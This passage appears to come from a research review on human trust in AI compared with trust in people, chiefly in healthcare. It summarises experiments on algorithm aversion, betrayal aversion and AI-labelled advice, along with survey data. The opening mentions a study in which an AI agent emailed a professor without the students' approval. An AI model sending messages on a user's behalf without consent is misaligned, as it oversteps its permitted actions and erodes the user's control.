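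The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the reaction to irreversibility alone, because the email, unlike the other tasks, also had an outside recipient and social consequences. Students also rated the email task the least successful, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work. The study used made-up documents and a test email account, so even the "high-stakes" task put no real grade at risk.

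Still, the students' wish to approve the email went well beyond their doubts about the agent's ability. Similarly, a patient might be content for a program to recommend a drug but want someone to confirm the order before she receives it. She might still want a chance to say no even if she thought the program very accurate.

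## How people trust machines differently from people

The students who objected when an AI agent emailed a professor without asking them might have been just as annoyed if a new human assistant had done it. Researchers compare a machine with a person doing the same job to find out which reactions are specific to machines.

### Intentions, mutual awareness and first impressions

Lee and See identify three main differences between trusting people and trusting automation. Automation has no intentions of its own. It isn't aware of its users the way people are aware of each other. People also often start trusting a machine because of its stated purpose, before anyone has seen it work.

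Lee and See think trust between people rests most fundamentally on loyalty, benevolence and shared values, which all depend on the trusted person's intentions. A machine has only the intentions of its designers, though people may credit it with motives, especially if it talks. Lee and See cite a brain-imaging study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. One region at the front of the brain became active when either a person or a computer cooperated, but part of the striatum, a deeper region, responded only when the partner was human.

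Mutual awareness matters because it can change how the trusted person behaves. A colleague who knows that someone trusts her may work harder to keep that trust. Pepijn Al considers this effect the purpose of trust and thinks machines cannot provide it.

The difference in how trust begins is less clear-cut. Romantic partners usually start by judging what the other person does and only later come to have faith in their motives. People who get a new machine may have only a description to judge. In one study that Lee and See cite, people thought a television set that supposedly specialised in news offered better content than a general one. Muir and Moray also found that faith comes first, but later researchers failed to replicate this. Lee and See don't consider the difference fundamental, because members of temporary teams also have to trust one another before they have a track record. A patient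 who first meets her surgeon on the morning of the operation is in the same position.

### One pump controller presented in two ways

Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, tested the effect of believing that one's partner is human. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some knew they were delegating to an automatic controller, while others thought it was another operator. Both groups were delegating to the same automatic controller, so any difference between them had to come from what they believed.

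They treated the two alike in many ways. Their trust dropped quickly when the pump performed worse, whoever they thought was running it. They also delegated more when they trusted their partner more, although this link was weaker for the supposed colleague. *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* describes a similar response to experience over 50 rounds of the Trust Game, in which people adjusted their investments to how trustworthy their partners were.

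In a second experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, participants who thought they seemed less trustworthy to their supposed colleague were more likely to hand him control of the pump. How trustworthy they thought they seemed made no such difference when they knew the controller was automatic.

Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people may feel they share responsibility with a human partner but remain responsible for whatever a machine does. If so, a junior doctor who suspects that a consultant doubts her judgement has a reason to pass him a difficult scan, since he will then share any blame. She has less reason to pass it to a program, which has no opinion of her and can't take blame. A hospital is very different from a juice plant where participants never met their supposed partner, but the idea suggests that replacing a colleague with an equally accurate program could change which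 cases a doctor hands over.

### Why one error can cost a machine so much trust

People often expect machines to be nearly perfect, which researchers call the perfect automation schema. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann's review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007), contrasts this with people's expectation that human advisers will make mistakes. According to Lee and See, Dzindolet and colleagues found that expecting near-perfection can lead people to stop using automation once they discover that it makes mistakes. People were also more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid.

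A single error can reverse someone's preference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a patient is 95% sure that her hospital's program is sound, meaning that it is wrong in 1% of cases. If it isn't sound, she thinks it is broken and wrong half the time. She is also 95% sure that her doctor is good, but she thinks a good doctor is wrong in 10% of cases and a bad one half the time. She then learns that each has made one mistake.

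| | Program | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy she expected before the mistake | 97% | 88% |
| Her confidence that it is sound, or the doctor good, after the mistake | 28% | 79% |
| Accuracy she expects after the mistake | 63% | 82% |

If a patient believes that a sound program hardly ever makes mistakes, a single mistake gives her strong evidence that the program is faulty. Her reasoning is correct given that belief, and she can judge the program more harshly than her doctor without being prejudiced against machines. She may also reasonably worry that a faulty program will repeat its error in every similar case, whereas her doctor may just have been tired. But if sound programs are wrong in 10% of cases, she has abandoned the program because she expected too much of it.

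### Betting on the worse forecaster

In the best-known experiments on this subject, people became less willing to use a forecasting model after seeing it make errors, even though it was more accurate than they were. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports these experiments, which comprised five studies with 2,367 participants in total. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's when the algorithm's is at least as good.

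In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They looked at real past applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and forecast how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate those forecasts were. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own next ten forecasts or the model's. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true rank.

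Betting on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, and betting on themselves $1.38. But those who had seen the model's forecasts were far less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts before choosing, and 83% of them saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

The pattern also appeared when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It appeared again when they chose between the model and another participant, so it wasn't just due to pride in their own forecasts. Pride may have played some part, though, since people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own.

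A desire for perfection doesn't fully explain these results. In the larger airline study, participants who had no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. Those who saw the model's results lowered their estimate for it to 15, and those who saw only their own results lowered their estimate for themselves to 8. So on this question, they learned about as much from their own errors as from the model's. But seeing the model's errors significantly reduced their general confidence in it, while seeing their own did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

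Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. That might justify giving a doctor a second chance, but it was a poor reason to bet on oneself in the first study, because participants got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts and so had little opportunity to improve.

### What later experiments found

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study, with 1,036 participants, partly because some similar studies had given weaker results, and it confirmed the effect. Later research by others is more mixed. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is consistent with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also had more confidence in the model than in human forecasters until they saw it perform.

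The results in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, are harder to reconcile with the original finding. Participants did a simulated medical X-ray task with help that supposedly came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the expert more than the AI, and the AI more than the novice. After errors, they forgave the AI as readily as they forgave the humans.

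It seems well established that people lose trust in a machine when they see it make mistakes, but less certain that they always judge it more harshly than they judge a person. Dietvorst and colleagues note that patients often don't see the algorithms used in their care. If a hospital's program makes occasional errors, doctors who see the errors may turn against it sooner than patients do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

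### Betrayal by people and by safety devices

If people shared Ryan's view that AI cannot betray anyone, they might fear betrayal by a doctor but not by a program. Two sets of experiments are relevant, though neither involved AI.

The economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser (2004) compared people's willingness to risk betrayal with their willingness to risk bad luck. In their game, a first player could take a safe 10 points or leave the outcome to a second player, who would either give them both 15 points or take 22 and leave the first player with 8. First players stated the lowest chance of getting 15 points at which they would give up the safe 10. In another version, a random draw chose between the same two outcomes. In either version, someone who cared only about their own average winnings would accept any chance above 29%. On average, the lowest chance players would accept was above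 50% when a person decided and below 40% when the draw did.

Losing 2 points because someone chose to take them apparently feels worse than losing them to chance, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser called betrayal aversion. If people see a program as more like a random draw than a person, they should accept somewhat worse odds from it than from a person, at least where they suspect that a person would cheat them. A cancer patient seldom suspects her oncologist of cheating her, so this advantage of the program may be small for her.

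Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) found that people feel worse about a harm, and want heavier punishment for it, when a device meant to prevent that harm causes it. Their participants also chose between pairs of air bags, smoke alarms and vaccines. For example, one air bag left a driver with a 2% risk of dying in a serious crash, while another left a 1% risk plus a 0.01% risk that the bag itself would kill her. Most people chose the more dangerous option to avoid the small risk of being harmed by the device. When Koehler and Gershoff replaced that risk with an equal one from another source, most people chose the safer option.

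These choices show that people treat harm from a protector as especially bad even when the protector is an object, but not that an air bag can betray anyone. Participants may have been angry with the manufacturer, which can break a promise, and a philosopher such as Ryan could say that anyone angry with the bag was mistaken. Nguyen's explanation, that objects betray us when they fail as parts of ourselves, doesn't fit well either, because participants were choosing between devices they had never used.

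The finding matters for medical programs whether or not the feeling is a mistake. A program that chooses cancer treatments is also meant to protect people, and it will sometimes choose a drug that kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. Some patients may refuse to use the program for that reason, even if its choices save many more people than they kill.

### Where AI stands among the people we trust

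How much people trust someone depends heavily on who that person is. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) combined 338 studies and found that, in experiments, the best predictors of whether people seemed trustworthy were their reputation and their closeness to the person trusting them. Comparing trust in AI with trust in humans may therefore give different results depending on whether the human is a sister or a stranger.

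In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) asked 289 adults in China and 288 in the United States to rate their trust in people and in AI on a scale from 1 to 5. They distinguished "embodied" AI, such as robotic vacuum cleaners and drones, from "disembodied" AI, such as chatbots.

| Object of trust | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
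| Embodied AI | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| Disembodied AI | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

In both countries, people trusted AI less than the people closest to them but much more than strangers. Americans trusted chatbots and similar software about as much as ordinary friends. But the questions didn't specify a task. Someone who trusts a robotic vacuum cleaner to clean the floor but distrusts a stranger with her house keys may or may not let a program choose her chemotherapy. The embodied AI category included both robotic vacuum cleaners and military robots, and trust in each kind of AI was measured with a single question. A longer questionnaire about AI in general gave a broadly similar ranking.

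In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 imaginary situations in which they needed guidance, some about facts and others about relations with people. For each situation, students moved a slider between an AI, such as ChatGPT, and a human adviser. Their preferences differed greatly by task, and they tended to prefer the AI for facts and the human for social matters.

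Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then used a mathematical model to study how the students reached these choices. The model treats a decision as evidence building up towards one option until it reaches a threshold. The average drift, or rate of build-up, was −1.26 (towards the AI) for factual questions and 0.70 (towards the human) for social ones. The starting point was 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, so the students didn't seem to begin with a general preference for either adviser. However, the AI always appeared on the left of the screen. The students also received no advice, so the study can't show whether they would have kept their preference for AI after a wrong answer, though the researchers suggest that trust given this quickly may be fragile.

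Danger may also shift trust towards people. Pearson et al. (2016) asked 126 participants to choose the safest route for a simulated military convoy when a human and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. The greater the risk participants perceived, the more they trusted the human.

Some people may turn to machines because they distrust other people. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* compared surveys from 38 countries and found that people tended to trust AI more in countries where they trusted one another less (a correlation of −0.35). Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which people from more corrupt countries more strongly preferred algorithms to human decision-makers. A machine's lack of motives may appeal to people who expect officials to cheat them.

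But in Zhang and colleagues' own data, individuals within both China and the United States who trusted other people more also tended to trust AI more. Both results can be true, because countries differ in many ways besides how much their people trust one another, including how good their public services are. A patient who distrusts doctors may therefore well distrust a program that takes their place.

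## Which serious decisions people refuse to leave to machines

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults about AI in healthcare. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% would be comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). But few people reject AI in medicine altogether. Respondents' answers depend on the task and on whether a person checks the result.

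### Which tasks Americans would hand over

Pew asked about eight tasks. For translating between patients and staff, 26% would let AI work alone, 52% would accept it if a person did a final review, and 12% wanted no AI at all. About half or more would let AI analyse scans and lab tests, or explain the results, with human review. AI decisions on insurance claims were the least accepted. 46% wanted no AI involved, and only 5% would let it decide alone. Few people wanted AI to make diagnoses alone.

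Pew also asked which uses of AI a provider should tell patients about. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) gives these figures:

| Use of AI | Want to be told |
|---|---|
| Analyse medical scans | 81% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explain lab results | 80% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% |

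Other polls show a similar divide between office work and medical decisions. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), 62.9% of 1,000 adults would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. EMARKETER's *Consumer trust in AI healthcare slips as familiarity proves key* cites a Sacred Heart University poll in which 41% were comfortable with AI sending health reminders, 24.7% with AI diagnosing conditions and 12.7% with AI in surgery. Sacred Heart University (2025) also found that 83.4% thought patients should be able to opt out of AI-driven care.

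People were more open to AI reading scans than deciding insurance claims, even though a missed tumour can kill and a rejected claim often costs only money, so danger alone doesn't explain Pew's ranking. They may be suspicious of whoever runs the program. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), at least half had little or no confidence in how insurance companies would handle healthcare AI, compared with 25% for doctors. Someone who thinks her insurer is looking for reasons to refuse her claim would not welcome a program that helps it find them faster.

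Comfort was also higher among people with higher incomes (43%) than among those with lower incomes (22%), and higher among men (36%) than among women (24%). Wealthier people may find it easier to get a second opinion if a program is wrong, though Pew didn't test that explanation. Pew weights its results to match the population, but the cumulative response rate was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it (Pasquini, 2026, *Methodology*). People who avoid surveys may feel differently about AI.

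### The difference a clinician's veto makes

Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports on a Gallup survey published in November 2026. Over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Both this result and Pew's could be right, because Pew's 60% were responding to the idea of a provider who relies on AI, with no mention of a veto. A patient may dislike the thought of her doctor relying on AI but accept the AI's decision if her doctor can reject it.

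The published Gallup results compare patients' comfort with AI-driven healthcare decisions to clinicians' beliefs about that comfort. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with such decisions, about 20 percentage points below the share of patients who were. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) presents the gap as a difference between patients' comfort and doctors' own, but a doctor could be happy to use AI herself and still underestimate her patients' comfort with it.

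Patients may value an AI's accuracy more than a clinician's power to overrule it. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports that a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit. The AI's accuracy mattered more than any other attribute, and participants preferred systems that performed at least as well as specialists.

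People often turn down a machine that is as accurate as a person, which is puzzling if they care so much about accuracy. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, mostly based on experiments from before chatbots were common.

### The fear of being treated as an average patient

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered 228 business students a free assessment of their stress levels. Some were told that a doctor would make the diagnosis, and others that a computer would. Both groups were told that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. Of the students offered the doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered the computer.

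In another of their experiments, participants compared two providers with different records of success at tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer. When both were human, people clearly preferred the better one. When the better one was a machine, their preference for it was significantly weaker.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is different about a patient. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the care was for somebody else, when the researchers described the AI as tailoring its advice to each patient, and when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. The last finding fits the Gallup result seven years later.

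The worry can be reasonable, because a program's data may omit a patient's other illness or her wishes, as tumour boards have found. But it can't justify everyone choosing the doctor when the doctor and the program are equally accurate overall. Suppose both are right in 84% of cases, and one patient in ten is unusual. The doctor is as accurate with unusual patients as with the rest, but the program is right about only half of the unusual ones. To reach 84% overall, the program must be right about nearly 88% of the others. Nine patients in ten would do slightly better with the program, including many who think of themselves as exceptions.

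A patient seldom knows for certain which group she belongs to, and she could reasonably ask how well the program has done with people like her. Current chatbots can also ask about her circumstances. Students in the 2019 experiment had no reason to expect that from the computer that tested for stress. A violinist could tell a chatbot that she needs feeling in her fingers, but she would still have to find out whether this changed its advice.

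### A machine without a mind

Many people hold a view similar to the argument that a machine cannot be trusted because it lacks motives. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on driving, legal, medical and military decisions. Participants preferred that people make such decisions, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. They objected to the machine even when its decision turned out well.

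Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice, or by making it seem more capable of feeling or more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. Longoni and colleagues had more success when they gave AI a supporting role, perhaps because finding skin cancer on a scan seems less of a moral decision than choosing whether to risk a patient's life.

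The evidence that beliefs about machines' minds cause the aversion is weaker than the evidence that the aversion exists. Bigman and Gray measured both and showed that the beliefs statistically accounted for part of the aversion. This would be expected if the beliefs caused the aversion, but people who already dislike the idea of a machine deciding may also say that machines can't think because it supports their view.

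*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, a 2025 paper by Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray, found that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from a New York Times ethics columnist. That doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the participants were judging advice, not giving a machine authority over anyone. A patient might find a chatbot's advice about stopping treatment wise and still be appalled if it made the decision.

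### Tasks that seem to have no right answer

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, propose that people distrust algorithms with tasks they consider subjective, those that depend on opinion or intuition instead of measurable facts. They ran four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. In one field study, they advertised dating or financial advice on Facebook, from either an algorithm or a person. The algorithm was at a greater disadvantage for dating advice.

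When Castelo and colleagues presented a task as more objective, participants became more willing to trust an algorithm with it. Participants also used an algorithm more for subjective tasks when it was made to seem better at understanding emotion. The researchers think people are wrong to believe that algorithms lack the abilities such tasks require.

Newer evidence supports the pattern but not the reason given for it. The Colombian students in Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas's 2025 study also preferred AI for facts and people for social matters. Insurance claims depend on written rules and so look more objective than most medical judgements, yet Pew's respondents rejected AI for claims more than for any other task. They may see claims as judgement calls, or they may not trust insurers.

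Choosing a cancer treatment involves objective questions, such as whether a drug shrinks a tumour, and subjective ones, such as whether three more months of life are worth constant nausea. A patient who accepts Castelo and colleagues' distinction might let a program estimate each drug's effects, then choose between the drugs with her doctor.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Some experiments found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to estimate something, gave them advice and let them revise their answer. In one experiment they had to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The researchers measured its influence like this:

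Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 pounds and was advised 160 would move to 154.5 if the advice came from the algorithm and to 153 if it came from other people.

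Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm when they predicted how popular songs would be and how attracted one person would be to another. Attraction seems as subjective as anything in Castelo and colleagues' studies, so subjectivity alone can't make people reject an algorithm. Two differences are that Logg and colleagues' participants kept control of the final answer and hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own.

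People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than others did, and were less accurate as a result. If doctors behave similarly, a hospital might find it harder to persuade them to use a good program than to persuade their patients.

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, Qin and colleagues tried to reconcile conflicting results from earlier research. They argue that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than humans and don't think the task needs to be tailored to the individual. When both conditions were met, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, the 0.50 difference would put about 69% of the ratings of humans above the average rating of AI.

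The meta-analysis supports Longoni and colleagues' explanation most strongly, because it identifies personal treatment as one of the two deciding conditions. It also explains why a better program may not win over a patient who thinks her case needs individual attention. However, it combines many kinds of task and machine, and most of the research behind it predates current models.

Americans don't seem to have become more welcoming of AI as it has improved. Lindell reports in *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* that the share of adults open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026 in polls for Ohio State University's medical centre. The share who thought AI could make healthcare more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. According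 to Qin and colleagues, acceptance depends on how capable people think AI is, and that perception can decline while the technology improves.

### Whether high stakes matter in themselves

Yam and colleagues conclude that Americans' openness to AI depends on what is at stake. In experiments, people also resist algorithms more when the consequences are serious. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The Extent of Algorithm Aversion in Decision-Making Situations with Varying Gravity*, asked people to choose between a human expert and an algorithm that was more likely to succeed. Participants rejected the algorithm more often for driving, reading brain scans and assessing criminal cases than for dating, recipes and weather forecasts.

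But those tasks differ in more than their stakes. A criminal case is also a moral matter, and a patient having a scan may want to be treated as an individual. To isolate the effect of stakes, researchers would need to keep the task the same and change only the consequences of an error. For example, they could compare people's willingness to accept a program's reading of a skin photograph when the spot is a harmless blemish and when it may be cancer. Polls can't separate these influences either, because medical decisions tend to be serious, personal and morally important all at once.

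High stakes are also a poor reason for choosing the less accurate option. Suppose a program is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and an expert in 15. Choosing the expert means five more mistakes, which hardly matters if the task is recommending recipes but is terrible if each mistake is a missed cancer. Filiz and colleagues therefore call the pattern a tragedy. High stakes do justify asking for stronger evidence that the program's error rate is 10%, and respondents to a poll about "AI" have usually seen no such evidence.

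### What people say and what they do

Many Americans already use AI for the kind of question they say they would rather leave to a doctor. In its June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that a quarter use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, although 60% were uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI. Nearly everyone who used chatbots for health information found them at least somewhat helpful. In the Ohio State poll, only 42% were open to AI in their care, but 51% had used it to help make important health decisions without consulting a professional.

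These answers are more consistent than they look. A woman who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore its answer, whereas a patient whose doctor relies on AI may not know which parts of her treatment the AI chose. Chatbots are also cheap and available at night, and people may use one because they have no doctor to ask.

Using AI doesn't prove that people trust it, either. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that only 4% of those who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy, and that 59% use it for research before seeing a doctor. Someone who takes a chatbot's suggestion to an appointment is asking a doctor to review it.

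Advice can still influence people who say they distrust its source, as in the cross-cultural study of AI moral advisers, though Everett and colleagues describe the evidence for this as still emerging. The reverse is better documented: people say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about it or think the risk is high. Qin and colleagues likewise found that preferences for AI were stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour.

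A poll can therefore overstate or understate how much people will depend on a machine. People in an experiment can change their minds about a moral dilemma without consequences, so the cross-cultural result doesn't show that they would let an AI system make the decision. But people can also let an AI's advice settle a serious decision without formally handing the decision over. Raynes and Maese report that about 14 million American adults have skipped a visit to a healthcare provider after using AI, so no clinician could override a wrong answer.

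## What contact with a person adds to trust

Someone who takes a chatbot's suggestion to a doctor gets a second opinion and also meets a person. Many people think that such meetings build trust, and that this is why they want a human involved in a serious decision. Contact can provide at least four things: signs of the other person's character, a sense of being heard, a chance to make one's case, and a shared stake in the outcome.

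Any of them could give someone better grounds for trust, either by providing evidence of how the other person will act or by making that person more likely to act well. Any of them could also strengthen trust without improving its grounds. After a friendly consultation, the woman with colon cancer may be more willing to accept her treatment, either because she has learned something that justifies this or just because she feels better.

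### What a consultation can supply

An oncologist's face and voice can reveal things his words leave out. If he answers a patient's questions about side effects at once but hesitates when she asks how long she will live, she learns which answer he is less sure of. A program that answers both questions in the same fluent prose doesn't give her that clue. But a confident voice can come from temperament as easily as from knowledge, and a patient who finds it reassuring may have no better reason to trust him than before.

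The paper *Feeling heard* defines the experience as having a voice and finding the listener attentive, empathetic and respectful, all of which depend on how the speaker sees the conversation. A study of employees with the same main title, *Feeling Heard*, found that some people felt heard only once the listener had acted on what they said. Those people had a good test of whether the listener used what they said. If a patient says she is a violinist and her oncologist looks for a drug that spares her fingers, she has evidence that he did. If he nods sympathetically but prescribes the drug he had already planned without considering her work, she may feel heard even though nothing she said made any difference.

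A patient puts her case for a narrower reason, to influence the decision. She can do this without meeting the people who decide, since a panel can give her case full weight after reading her letter. A nurse can make her feel heard but may have no power over the plan. Her trust is better founded when speaking lets her correct the record, for instance by explaining that a "drug allergy" in her notes was really a stomach bug. Speaking should also ease her fear of being treated as an average patient. But if the hospital invites her to speak after it has settled the plan, her trust may grow for no good reason.

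A shared stake gives the other person a reason to take care. A pilot who will be on the plane wants it to be safe. An oncologist risks much less than his patient, but he may dread telling her family that the treatment failed, and he will have to face her at the next appointment. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to care or to be emotionally invested in a relationship. Contact can also make a stake look larger than it is, as when a doctor says "we'll fight this together" but his bonus depends on keeping costs down. Some stakes encourage worse decisions. For example, a doctor who fears complaints may order tests the patient doesn't need.

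### The same words credited to a person or to AI

Researchers can test how much it matters that a person is speaking by keeping the words fixed and changing only the stated author. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked participants to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote a reply. The researchers told each recipient that the reply was from a person or from AI, and for some recipients this was false.

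In all, 456 people rated their replies on a scale from 1 to 7. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean teaching page on statistics that reruns the study's public data, gives these differences:

| What recipients rated | Effect of AI writing the reply | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| Feeling that the responder understood them | +0.72 | −0.70 |
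| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

Replies honestly labelled as AI made people feel about as heard as those honestly labelled as human, because the advantage of the AI's writing nearly cancelled out the penalty for the AI label. The label had the largest effect on connection, a score that included a question about trust, and the smallest on whether the reply captured what people had said. If the effects of the writing and the label simply add, an honestly labelled AI reply would score about 0.3 points lower on connection than an honestly labelled human one. The human writers were untrained strangers, and a good nurse might have done better. USC (2024), the researchers' university, reported that people who felt more positive about AI penalised the label less.

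Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told participants that people had written some of them. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them. Participants gave lower ratings if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

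These participants seem to have valued the thought that somebody cared, although no person had written to them. The human label made their response stronger but no better justified. But both studies were about emotional support, and someone can find a stranger's message comforting and still not trust the stranger with a decision about chemotherapy.

Medical advice is closer to that decision. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people four short online exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers credited the answers to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor working with AI. The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the second had 1,230 participants representative of the British population.

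In the first study, participants rated answers labelled as a doctor's as more reliable and more empathic than the same answers labelled as coming from AI or from AI and a doctor together, by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations. The label didn't affect how easy they found the answers to understand. The second study gave similar results, and participants were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI had helped to produce it. Naming a doctor alongside AI didn't reduce these effects. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them, so only the label that named both was accurate.

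People's interest in using the service differed much less. When Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, 19.3% of those who thought a doctor had written the answers saved it, compared with 18.5% of those who thought AI had and 22.9% of those who thought both had. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

A doctor's use of AI can also affect how people see the doctor. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment with 1,276 adults. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 for a doctor described without any mention of AI, 3.62 for one described as using AI for diagnosis, and 3.66 even for one described as using it only for administration. However, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* notes that some earlier studies found people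 equally accepting of doctors with and without AI support.

### Whether the AI penalty is a prejudice

Participants may simply have been biased, since the words were identical. Altay and Gilardi (2024) provide some support for this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. They showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made the headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. Participants apparently assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely on its own.

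A patient usually can't tell good medical advice from bad by reading it, so it is sensible to ask who wrote it. If she has reason to think that doctors make fewer mistakes than chatbots, a label naming the source is evidence of the advice's quality, even if it misleads her in an experiment where the researchers control the words. Her preference for doctors becomes unreasonable when she has good figures on how often each is wrong and ignores them. The labelling experiments didn't give participants such figures, so they show that people discount AI advice but not that they discount it too much.

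### Attempts to repeat the results

More recent experiments have found a weaker and less consistent penalty. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice for someone facing a break-up. GPT-4 wrote half of the texts and people wrote the other half. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, readers rated GPT-4's advice higher in overall quality, and the label had no reliable effect. But the researchers excluded 288 other people who couldn't recall what they had been told about who wrote the texts, so the label may have been too easy to miss.

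The second experiment, with 500 participants, showed the label on every page, and part of the penalty for the AI label returned. On a scale from 1 to 5, advice labelled as human scored 3.91 for quality and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. Readers were also less likely to think that an author labelled as AI had been through similar emotions or situations, but the label didn't reliably change how well they thought the author had recognised the person's feelings. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have grown used to friendly AI writing. Their participants also judged advice meant for someone else, whereas participants in Yin and colleagues' study had described their own troubles.

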